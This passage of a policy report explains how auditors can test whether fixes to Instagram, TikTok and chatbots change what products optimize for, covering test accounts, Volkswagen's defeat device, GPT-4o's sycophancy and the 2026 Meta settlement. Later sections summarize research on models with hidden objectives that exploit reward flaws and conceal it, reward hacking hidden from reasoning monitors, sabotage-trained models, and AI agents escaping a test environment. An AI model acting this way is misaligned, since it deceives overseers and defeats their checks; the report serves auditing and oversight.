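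Meta's own guidelines also defined "mature". In *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* (Hendrix, 2025), Béjar said in an interview that all the eating-disorder content he had studied seemed to fit a PG-13 rating. A feed could therefore do well on Alice's measure and still show a teenager one diet video after another. Alice's *Evaluation of Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) describes the work as a "collaborative effort with Meta", so an independent auditor should repeat it with a definition of harm that Meta didn't write.

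### Ask users for their records

People can donate data by downloading their platform history and giving it to researchers, or by installing software that records what they see. Their accounts reflect years of ordinary, messy use, which test accounts lack. Donated histories can also cover the months before a fix, which helps auditors who start work after the company has launched it.

The Mozilla Foundation used data donation in 2022 to test YouTube's user controls. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded over 500 million recommendations and added a button for rejecting a video. For a randomly chosen group, the button sent YouTube no feedback. Compared with that group, "Not interested" prevented about 11% of similar recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Fairplay saw no lasting effect when its testers pressed "not interested" on Instagram.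 The platforms differ, but an 11% effect would be almost impossible to notice on a handful of test accounts, while a large donation study can detect it.

People who volunteer are often more worried about a platform than most of its users are. Teenagers need a parent's consent as well as their own. A download may list the videos someone watched but not those they skipped, so it can't show everything the feed offered.

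Companies can also shut such projects down. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson and other New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through a browser extension. Facebook said they had collected data without authorization and put privacy at risk, while the researchers pointed out that the volunteers had chosen to take part.

### Broken features and unchanged targets

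None of these studies was designed to show whether a company changed what its feed optimizes for. Safety tools such as bullying filters can work or fail whether or not the ranking formula has changed. Showing that most of Instagram's safety tools don't work therefore doesn't show that Instagram still optimizes for engagement, which needs its own evidence.

The difference is easy to see in an earlier experiment by Edelson, in *Teen Experiences on Social Media*. She created a 13-year-old and a 23-year-old on Instagram and TikTok, watched sexually suggestive videos to the end and scrolled quickly past most others. She then scored the videos from 0 (not suggestive) to 2 (explicit), weighted by how long they were on screen. These are the averages for the first 40 minutes:

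| | Adult account | Teen account | How much lower for the teen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | 1.50 | 1.35 | 10% |
| TikTok | 0.54 | 0.05 | 91% |

TikTok protected the teen account from this kind of video far better than Instagram did. But TikTok could have done this with a filter while still ranking the remaining videos by predicted viewing time, so the low score doesn't show what TikTok optimizes for.

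Edelson scored the videos herself and reported on one pair of accounts, though she says her other tests gave similar results. The *Wall Street Journal* ran related tests with her in 2024, which Meta called "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram". According to Engadget's *Instagram is reportedly recommending sexual Reels to teens as young as 13*, Meta's own safety staff had run the same test with similar results.

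### Does the feed still follow attention?

Edelson varied the accounts' ages and tried to have them all linger on the same kind of video. To find out whether a feed responds to attention, an auditor should instead keep the age the same and vary how long each account lingers.

The *Wall Street Journal* did part of this in 2021 with automated TikTok accounts. One of them paused on sad videos, and after 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos it got were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests. To use such a test to judge a fix, an auditor needs a matched account that doesn't linger and a second round after the fix:

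1. Set up 80 pairs of new accounts with the same stated age, phone model and city.
2. Give half the pairs a topic linked to the alleged harm, such as dieting, and the other half a harmless one, such as trains.
3. For an hour a day over a week, have one account in each pair, chosen at random, watch videos on its topic to the end and leave others after three seconds. Have its partner spend just as long watching videos chosen at random.
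4. Have both accounts swipe through the next 200 videos at the same speed. Ask people who don't know which account is which to count the videos on the topic.
5. Repeat all of this with new accounts after the fix. If the fix covers only teens, run adult accounts in both rounds to catch unrelated changes to the feed.

The result is the gap between the accounts in each pair. If 30% of the lingering account's videos are about dieting and its partner gets 5%, the gap is 25 percentage points. Here are some invented results:

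| Round | Diet gap | Train gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 25 | 26 | The feed follows attention |
| After, version A | 24 | 26 | The fix changed almost nothing |
| After, version B | 4 | 25 | A filter limits diet videos, but the feed still follows attention |
| After, version C | 8 | 8 | Attention now counts for much less on every topic |

Version B may be an excellent fix for teenagers with eating disorders, but the train gap shows that the rest of the feed works as before. If the gap typically varies by 10 points from pair to pair, 40 pairs per topic are enough to detect a change of about 6 points.

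A feed can follow attention without optimizing for engagement. A company trying to show people what they value might also treat watching as a sign of interest, since someone who watches train videos to the end probably likes trains. A tester can tell these two goals apart by adding an account that lingers on diet videos but taps "not interested" on each one. If the diet videos keep coming, the feed gives more weight to what the user watches than to what the user asks for. Fairplay's testers saw this pattern with videos of graphic injuries, but they had no matched account for comparison.

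A small gap doesn't prove that the product has a new target either. The company may have switched from rewarding viewing time to rewarding replies or frequent visits, so the auditor should repeat the test with accounts that differ in how often they comment or open the app.

Meta is testing another fix, a limit on how many posts of one type a teen sees in a session, for topics such as nutrition, weightlifting and coping with anxiety. This limit could make the results harder to interpret. The auditor can detect it by having some accounts linger on diet videos for 5 seconds and others for 10, 20 or 40. With a limit, the share of diet videos should rise with viewing time and then level off. If Meta had reduced the weight on viewing time instead, the share would rise more slowly from the start.

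Test accounts are artificial, but this matters less when comparing a pair of accounts than when counting harmful posts, because both accounts in the pair are equally artificial. It still matters because a new account has little history, so a few seconds of lingering may affect its feed more than an established user's. Histories donated by real users can show whether their feeds also follow what they watch.

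### How Volkswagen passed the test

A company that knows exactly how regulators will test its product can design it to behave well during the test and worse the rest of the time. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015. The official emissions test ran each car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software, a "defeat device" under US law, recognized the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and down on the road.

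In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured two Volkswagens on the road with portable equipment. California regulators tested the same cars in their laboratory. The table compares the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, with the legal limit:

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
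| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times |

The researchers also drove a BMW diesel, which mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the high readings weren't simply a result of testing outdoors.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen then offered a software fix and recalled the cars that December to install it. When California tested the cars again, regulators ran one part of the standard test repeatedly, and emissions kept rising as the car ran. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015 and said the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

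Cigarette vents also lowered the reading in a standard test, but they worked the same way for everyone and didn't need to detect the testing machine. A social media company could detect testers more easily than a carmaker, because a test account often has no friends, a new phone and suspiciously regular scrolling. There is no public evidence that Meta or TikTok gives such accounts a safer feed. The closest documented case involves Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported in December 2025, from internal documents, that Meta staff had identified the searches people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library, then ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Meta replied that deleting the scams removed them from its platforms as well as from the library.

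A company can also pass a known test without cheating, by fixing only the published example. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that searching Instagram for "gymnastics" led to accounts of young children with predatory comments. By July 2025 that search no longer did, but Fairplay's testers found that Instagram suggested a longer phrase that led to similar accounts.

Shortly after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests without describing them in advance. The same approach works for apps:

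- Publish the method but keep the exact search terms, accounts and dates secret until the test is over.
- Draw search terms at random from a long list that includes misspellings, slang and other languages. Compare the results for terms that earlier studies published with those for new ones. If Instagram blocks 95% of the published terms but 40% of the new ones, it has mostly fixed the examples.
- Use accounts of different ages and histories, on old and new phones and ordinary home connections, and vary how they scroll.
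- Tell the company about dangerous flaws promptly, as the 2026 researchers did with Instagram and Snapchat, but keep some tests in reserve to check the repair.
- Test again at irregular intervals, since companies can remove features or let them decay without an announcement.
- Compare test accounts with donated data from real users of the same age. If the test accounts consistently see a much safer feed, find out why before trusting the results.

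## Apply the tests to chatbots and language models

A chatbot writes its answers instead of ranking existing posts, so an auditor has no ranking formula to compare before and after a fix. Its developer still decides what it should optimize for, both in the reward signals (the ratings the model is trained to raise) and in the product metrics that managers use to choose which version to release. A company can add filters, break reminders and parental controls around the model without changing those signals or metrics.

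### How reward signals shape a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Separate signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, much as X weights likes and replies in its ranking formula.

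A ranking formula runs every time someone opens the app, but reward signals act only during training. Afterwards their influence is spread across billions of numbers inside the model and can't be found by reading the code. Dropping a signal changes nothing for users until the company trains and releases another model. If engineers build that model on top of the old one, it may keep behavior learned from the dropped signal. An auditor needs the history of the signals used to train each version and also has to test the model itself.

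Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. A company that keeps releasing whichever version brings people back most often is selecting for return visits, even if no reward signal includes them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its replies told people what they wanted to hear. The replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong.

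The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one. An update adds a thumbs-up signal that raises the flattering answer's relative score by 2 points, and another change that does the same. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 1 point ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training makes flattery more common. A team that tested each change separately would have approved both.

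The risk was already known. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found that people, and models trained on people's preferences, sometimes rate a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. OpenAI's staff had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch review had no test for it. The tests the company did run looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' unease and launched the update.

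Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in the test were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, but it attributes the launch to users' positive signals in general. An auditor would want to read the launch review to see whether return visits counted in the decision.

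By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving badly, and it fixed the problem in two steps. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. In this report's terms, that was an added feature, because the model trained on the new signals was still answering users. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That undid the change of target, though the older version had presumably also learned to earn users' approval.

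### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, relying on testers' judgment if necessary, even when A/B results look good. This rule lets OpenAI put a safety concern ahead of users' approval, whereas TikTok's guardrail limited a safety tool to protect engagement. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows the rule by looking for versions that the company held back even though users preferred them.

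The table sorts this and later measures by whether they touch the target.

| Measure | What it changes | Does it touch the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the earlier GPT-4o (April 2025) | The model that answers | Yes, by undoing the change |
| Blocking launches over sycophancy (May 2025) | Launch rules | Yes, if OpenAI enforces it |
| Using feedback differently (by August 2025) | Probably the reward signals | Probably, by an unstated amount |
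| Declaring that time spent isn't the measure of success (August 2025) | Stated goals | Only if launch rules follow |
| Break reminders (August 2025) | A message in long sessions | No |
| Parental controls (September 2025) | Settings on linked teen accounts | No |
| Training against emotional reliance (October 2025) | The model and its safety tests | Yes, for that behavior |

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI declares that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but this metric doesn't distinguish someone who returns every night because they have become dependent on the chatbot from someone who returns with another spreadsheet to fix.

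Two months later, in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal by attracting new users alone, but it is still a target for frequency of use, and a company can pursue it while honestly claiming not to maximize time spent. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. Advertising makes each visit worth more to the company, so an auditor should compare the launch rules from before and after the ads arrived.

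The break reminder appears during long sessions and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". As with Instagram's reminder, an auditor should check how often people stop. Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots has required such a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Legislators dropped a provision from an earlier draft that would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more. That provision came much closer to regulating what the product optimizes for.

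The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off features such as memory and voice, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs that the teenager may be in danger. The teenager has to accept the link and can later break it, but OpenAI then tells the parent. As with Instagram's parental supervision, the benefit depends first on how many families sign up.

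The October 2025 change went further, because OpenAI retrained the model. The company reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard and the grading was automated, so the result needs outside confirmation, but the difference is a large change in what the model does.

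A score for the model's answers doesn't show what happened to users. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Repeating this estimate with the same method after the update would be better evidence on harm than any such score. Surveys would help too. In a four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

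Some users wanted back the behavior that a fix had removed. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many people protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Those users may well have been the people most attached to it, so the low share doesn't mean the risk was low.

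### How to test a chatbot for flattery

With access to the reward signals, an auditor can adapt the reranking test:

1. Take 10,000 real prompts and have the model write several answers to each.
2. Score the answers with all the reward signals, then again with the thumbs-up signal's weight set to zero.
3. Count how often the top answer changes, and have people who don't know which is which judge whether the new winner is less flattering.

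If the winner changes for 8% of prompts and the new winner is usually less flattering, the signal was pushing toward flattery. The test may understate this effect, because over many rounds of training a model can learn to write answers more flattering than any in the sample. A stronger test is to train two small copies of the model, one with the signal and one without, and compare them.

Someone without that access can show the chatbot the same essay in two separate conversations, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and ask for a grade out of ten. Suppose that, over several hundred essays, the grades average 8.1 for the user's own work and 6.6 for the stranger's. Since the essays are identical, the 1.5-point gap measures flattery. If a fix cuts the gap to 0.3 for essays but leaves it at 1.5 for business plans, the company has fixed only the publicized example.

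Test conversations also have to be long enough. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, so a test that stops after one question could miss the failure that matters most to a lonely or suicidal user.

The essay test can also help show where a company made a fix. Many companies sell developers direct access to their models, without the consumer app's system prompt. If the gap closes in the app but remains when a tester queries the model directly, the company probably changed the app's instructions rather than the model. The tester has to confirm that both use the same version of the model.

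### Character.AI takes away the chat

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, chose a more drastic fix than a reminder. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms the cutoff in its guide to the service.

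Nothing in the announcement changed what the product optimizes for. Adults could still chat, and Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company planned new video, story and streaming features to keep teens engaged. But if the harm comes from long private conversations with a character, a teenager who can't have them is safe from that harm on Character.AI, whatever the model has learned to maximize. In the table at the start of this report, the change belongs in the top row, and the column depends on whether teenagers get around the ban or go elsewhere.

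Minors can get around the ban by passing as adults. Character.AI said it would estimate ages with its own model and outside tools. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that those checks drew questions on the same day that child safety advocates praised the ban. Suppose the checks catch 80% of minors, and half of those caught move to another companion app that is just as risky. Exposure among Character.AI's former teenage users then falls by 40%, while the company's records show a fall of 80%.

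Ending the chats could hurt someone who depends on them. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared the cutoff could lead to self-harm or suicide and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company had tried to soften the cutoff by first limiting chat to two hours a day, lowering that limit over the following weeks, and listing mental health resources. An auditor should measure harm during the withdrawal separately from harm a year later, because a fix could increase harm at first and reduce it later.

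### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Reward signals show what a company trained its model to do, but the model can learn something else from them. A model trained to give helpful answers might learn to give whatever answers the rater scores highly. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model in 2025 to test whether auditors could detect this, and described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

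Researchers invented 52 flaws in the software that rates a model's answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs in them. They trained a model on documents describing these flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them, and finally trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited some flaws that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. That suggests it had learned the general aim of getting high scores and not just a list of habits.

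Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Access probably made the difference, but four teams are too few to be sure, since if one team had failed by chance, it would have been the restricted one a quarter of the time. Because the fourth team lacked both weights and data, the result doesn't show which an auditor needs more.

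Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone tended to fixate on its first idea and solved the same puzzle 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The key tools were software that interprets activity inside the model and a search of the training data by meaning, neither of which is available to an auditor who can only chat with the model.

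Later findings on access are less simple. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it tended not to admit to. An AI investigator examined each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals, by having a second AI write many varied fragments of text for the model to continue. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models but not others, partly because the investigator often made poor use of the results.

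Flattery and emotional bonding were among the 14 behaviors. The investigator found both reliably just by chatting, because they show up in ordinary answers. Outside testers therefore have a good chance of catching the faults that matter most in a consumer chatbot. Chatting is less likely to reveal secret loyalties and other behaviors that appear only in particular situations.

To judge a fix, comparing the model before and after it is more useful than studying one version alone. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary text, such as random web pages. At each point in the text, a language model gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a score. The method subtracts the old model's scores from the new model's and lists the words whose scores rise most often. After training on baking documents, for instance, a model may give "cake" a higher score even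 in unrelated text.

On a model with the 52 planted flaws, this method found words related to more than a third of them in one pass, without anyone specifying what to look for. It misses most of the flaws, but it gives an auditor a list of leads. It needs only the scores from both versions, which is less access than the successful teams had. Chat apps don't show users these scores. A regulator could require companies to keep the version from before a fix so that auditors can make this comparison.

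In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on November 25, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how far it could see into a model.

| Audit question | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | More queries and a larger auditing network |
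| Did the company substitute a different answer for the model's real one? | Access to the model's internals |
| Is the model lying? | A first look inside the model, with modest help from queries and size |

For a sycophancy audit, this suggests that many paired prompts may be enough to measure flattery, and that access matters more if the auditor suspects the company of tampering with the evidence. The first two results come from small classifiers, not chatbots, so the pattern may not carry over exactly.

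Real investigations can be much more limited. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

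Auditors do better when a model doesn't conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the process Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained those three to conceal the sabotage, so the result shows that the process can catch an obvious problem. Five models are too few to estimate how often the process would miss such a problem or raise a false alarm.

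### When a penalty hides the symptom

A company can also train a model to stop showing the signs of a problem while the problem continues. Google measured this in one of its own training runs and disclosed the result in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details.

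Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, some learn to take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Their written reasoning often mentions these shortcuts, which makes them easier to catch. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

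If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, these figures can be combined. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

Unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop must have come from the model using fewer of the telltale words about each shortcut, not from taking fewer shortcuts. Judging the penalty by those words would have suggested a large improvement when the model was cheating more.

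Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. The penalty may not have caused the 26% rise, because the model was still rewarded for high scores and could have learned more shortcuts anyway. The run was small, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

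The same thing could happen with flattery. If OpenAI penalized phrases such as "great question", the model could stop using them and still tell a user that a bad business plan is brilliant. An auditor should ask which tests and classifiers the company used as reward signals, because a model can learn to score well on those without improving in other ways. The essay test is good evidence only if nobody has trained the model to pass it, so auditors need to keep its prompts secret, just like the search terms in a test of Instagram.

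## Reach a verdict on a remedy: the 2026 Meta settlement

By this stage an auditor may have conflicting findings. For example, the company may have changed its ranking formula but kept its old launch rules, or users may spend fewer minutes on the product late at night without getting more sleep. A court needs a verdict on whether what the product optimizes for changed and whether the harm fell.

### A rule for combining the findings

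The auditor should conclude that the target changed only if both the ranking and the launch rules did. The new ranking has to move more posts than routine retraining does and favor the old target less. The launch rules must also stop favoring that target, or later A/B tests will gradually restore it. For a chatbot, the reward signals take the place of the ranking formula.

The auditor should conclude that the harm fell only if the measurement on the original half page improved more among everyone due to get the fix than in a comparable group without it. The difference must exceed the margin of error and remain after counting what people did on other apps and accounts. The people most at risk must also be no worse off.

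If the evidence is missing, the answer to that question is no. The National Cancer Institute likewise put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that light cigarettes were safer. The auditor should still record whether the answer is no because a good test found no evidence or because nobody ran one.

| | Harm fell | No fall shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Target unchanged** | Keep the fix and measure again every year | Strengthen or replace the fix |
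| **Target changed** | Keep both, and watch for the old target returning | Go back to the harm pathway, because the new target may have missed it |

How much a finding changes an auditor's belief should depend on how much more likely the finding is if the harm fell than if it didn't. Suppose an auditor starts with a 25% belief that a bedtime fix gave teens more sleep, or odds of 1 to 3. A randomized test then shows that teens who got the fix slept longer. A good test might show this 80% of the time if the fix works, and 2.5% of the time by chance if it doesn't. The finding is therefore 32 times as likely if the fix works, so the auditor multiplies the odds by 32. They become 32 to 3, or about 91%.

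Suppose the auditor learns only that 90% of teens kept the fix switched on. If the chance of seeing that is 90% for a fix that works and 60% for one that doesn't, the odds that the fix works rise to 1.5 to 3, a probability of 33%. A press release about fifty safety tools barely changes the odds, since a company would publish it whether or not the fix worked.

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

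| Finding | What it helps decide | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized test that measures the injury | Whether the harm fell | Missing harm that moved to another app or to a small group |
| Launch decisions before and after the fix | Whether the target changed | Judging only from the rejected fixes that plaintiffs quote |
| Reranking test | Whether the feed's order changed | Assuming that the new order did people good |
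| Matched test accounts | Whether the feed still follows attention | Treating a broken filter as proof of the target |
| Number of people using a tool | How far the fix reached | Treating use as benefit |
| Employees' messages | Where to look next | Treating one person's opinion as company policy |

### What Meta agreed to

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the company settled with nearly every state eight days later, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, making the settlement enforceable in court. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

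The main terms below apply to users under 18. They come from Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Type of term | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|
| Limits on amount | Stop use after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Mute most notifications at night and in school hours. Show a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in total |
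| Changes to what teens see | Hide like counts. Block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. Keep the existing 13+ content setting |
| Optional settings | Offer a feed without personalized recommendations, and a way to turn off autoplay. Parents can require either |
| Measurement and oversight | Accept an independent auditor. Regularly evaluate how often teens have harmful experiences. Respond to 90% of teens' reports of harmful content within six hours |

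Meta also has to get better at detecting users who are under 18 or under 13. All the other protections depend on this, because a teen Meta mistakes for an adult gets none of them. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that the judgment sets numerical standards for accuracy. In return, the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its model to detect under-13s.

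The two announcements differ on some details. California's describes a ban on showing like counts to minors, while Meta's describes hiding them by default, which could let teens switch them back on. In Project Daisy, about 65% of users did that. An auditor should work from the judgment's exact wording rather than either side's summary.

None of the announced terms changes how the personalized feed ranks posts. The content setting is a filter, so Instagram can still use the old formula to rank the posts that pass it. The optional feed comes closest to changing the ranking, since it removes personalization for teens who choose it, but the usual feed remains the default. When hiding likes was an opt-in choice, 0.72% of people took it. The same share of Instagram's roughly 13 million US teens would be about 94,000. Meta will remind teens about the optional feed and parents can impose it, so the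 share who use it may well be higher.

Several terms also require Meta only to keep protections it already had, including private accounts by default and the 13+ setting. These terms are useful because they stop Meta from weakening or removing those protections, but they can't explain any fall in harm after August 2026.

According to Meta, most of the terms last ten years, but they cover named features that may matter much less by then. In 2016 Instagram was just replacing its chronological feed with a ranked one, and Reels didn't exist. If teens spend most of their time talking to AI characters in 2034, a rule about autoplay won't help them much.

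### Why the payment totals differ

Published totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion, mainly because they count different deals. California puts the multistate settlement at "up to $17 billion", and PPC Land puts the maximum at $17.2 billion. Meta's figure is about $18 billion. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, explains that a separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Texas's part would then be a little under $1 billion.

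The number of attorneys general varies for the same reason. California's list of 51 leaves out Texas, Florida and New Mexico. Adding Texas gives the 52 in Meta's announcement.

Only about 70% of the money is certain. Meta will pay roughly $12.7 billion in yearly installments over a decade. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each make a matching payment. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. California will receive $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, depending on how much of the conditional money Meta pays.

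California says that if other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit will drop to one hour and its night block will expand to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join, arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." This is a fair description of substitution, though a company that wanted its competitors to face the same limits would also say it. But if they join, Meta owes up to $5.3 billion more and loses another hour of each heavy user's day, so it isn't obvious that Meta gains.

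Meta's accounts may show whether it expected to make the conditional payment. It said it would record an expense of about $10 billion for the agreement. The guaranteed part, ten yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion, is worth about $9.8 billion today at a 5% interest rate, which is close to that expense. This suggests that Meta didn't consider the conditional payment probable, though it may have set some money aside earlier.

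### Who would reach the two-hour limit

The two-hour daily limit allows 14 hours a week. According to the undated Meta document mentioned earlier, 407,000 US teens, about 3% of Instagram's US teen users, spent more than 28 hours a week on the app. If the limit holds, each of them will lose more than half of that time.

| Hours a week, spread evenly | Hours left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | None |
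| 14 | 14 | None |
| 21 | 14 | 33% |
| 28 | 14 | 50% |
| 42 | 14 | 67% |

To estimate how many teens the limit affects, we need to know how many spend between 14 and 28 hours a week. One simple assumption that fits the 3% is that the share of teens above a given number of hours halves with every extra 5.6 hours. Then 1 teen in 32, or 3.1%, spends more than 28 hours (five halvings), and about 18% spend more than 14 hours (two and a half halvings).

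| Daily limit | Teens who would reach it | Teens who wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 18%, or 2.3 million | 82% |
| One hour, if rivals join | 42%, or 5.5 million | 58% |

Under this assumption, the share of teens who reach the limit happens to equal the share of total teen time the limit removes. So the two-hour limit is a substantial fix. It would cut total teen use by about 18%, far more than TikTok's 5% guardrail would have allowed, and all of that reduction would come from heavy users, the people most of the lawsuits are about.

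The other 82% lose no time and keep the same ranking. A girl who watches diet videos for 90 minutes a day can go on doing so. Someone who used to spend four hours on the app now spends two, but Instagram still chooses the posts in the same way. As in the three-post example, a cap can cut time far more than it cuts harm if the worst posts come first. The order of the posts matters less for lost sleep, so the cap should do better there.

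These estimates could be off in either direction. The limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, including any second accounts that Meta detects, so a teen who spends 90 minutes on Instagram and 45 on Facebook would lose 15 minutes even though their time on each app is under the limit. Use also varies from day to day, so someone who spends four hours on each weekend day and hardly any time on weekdays would lose four hours from a ten-hour week. On the other hand, direct messages are exempt, and the 28 hours may include them.

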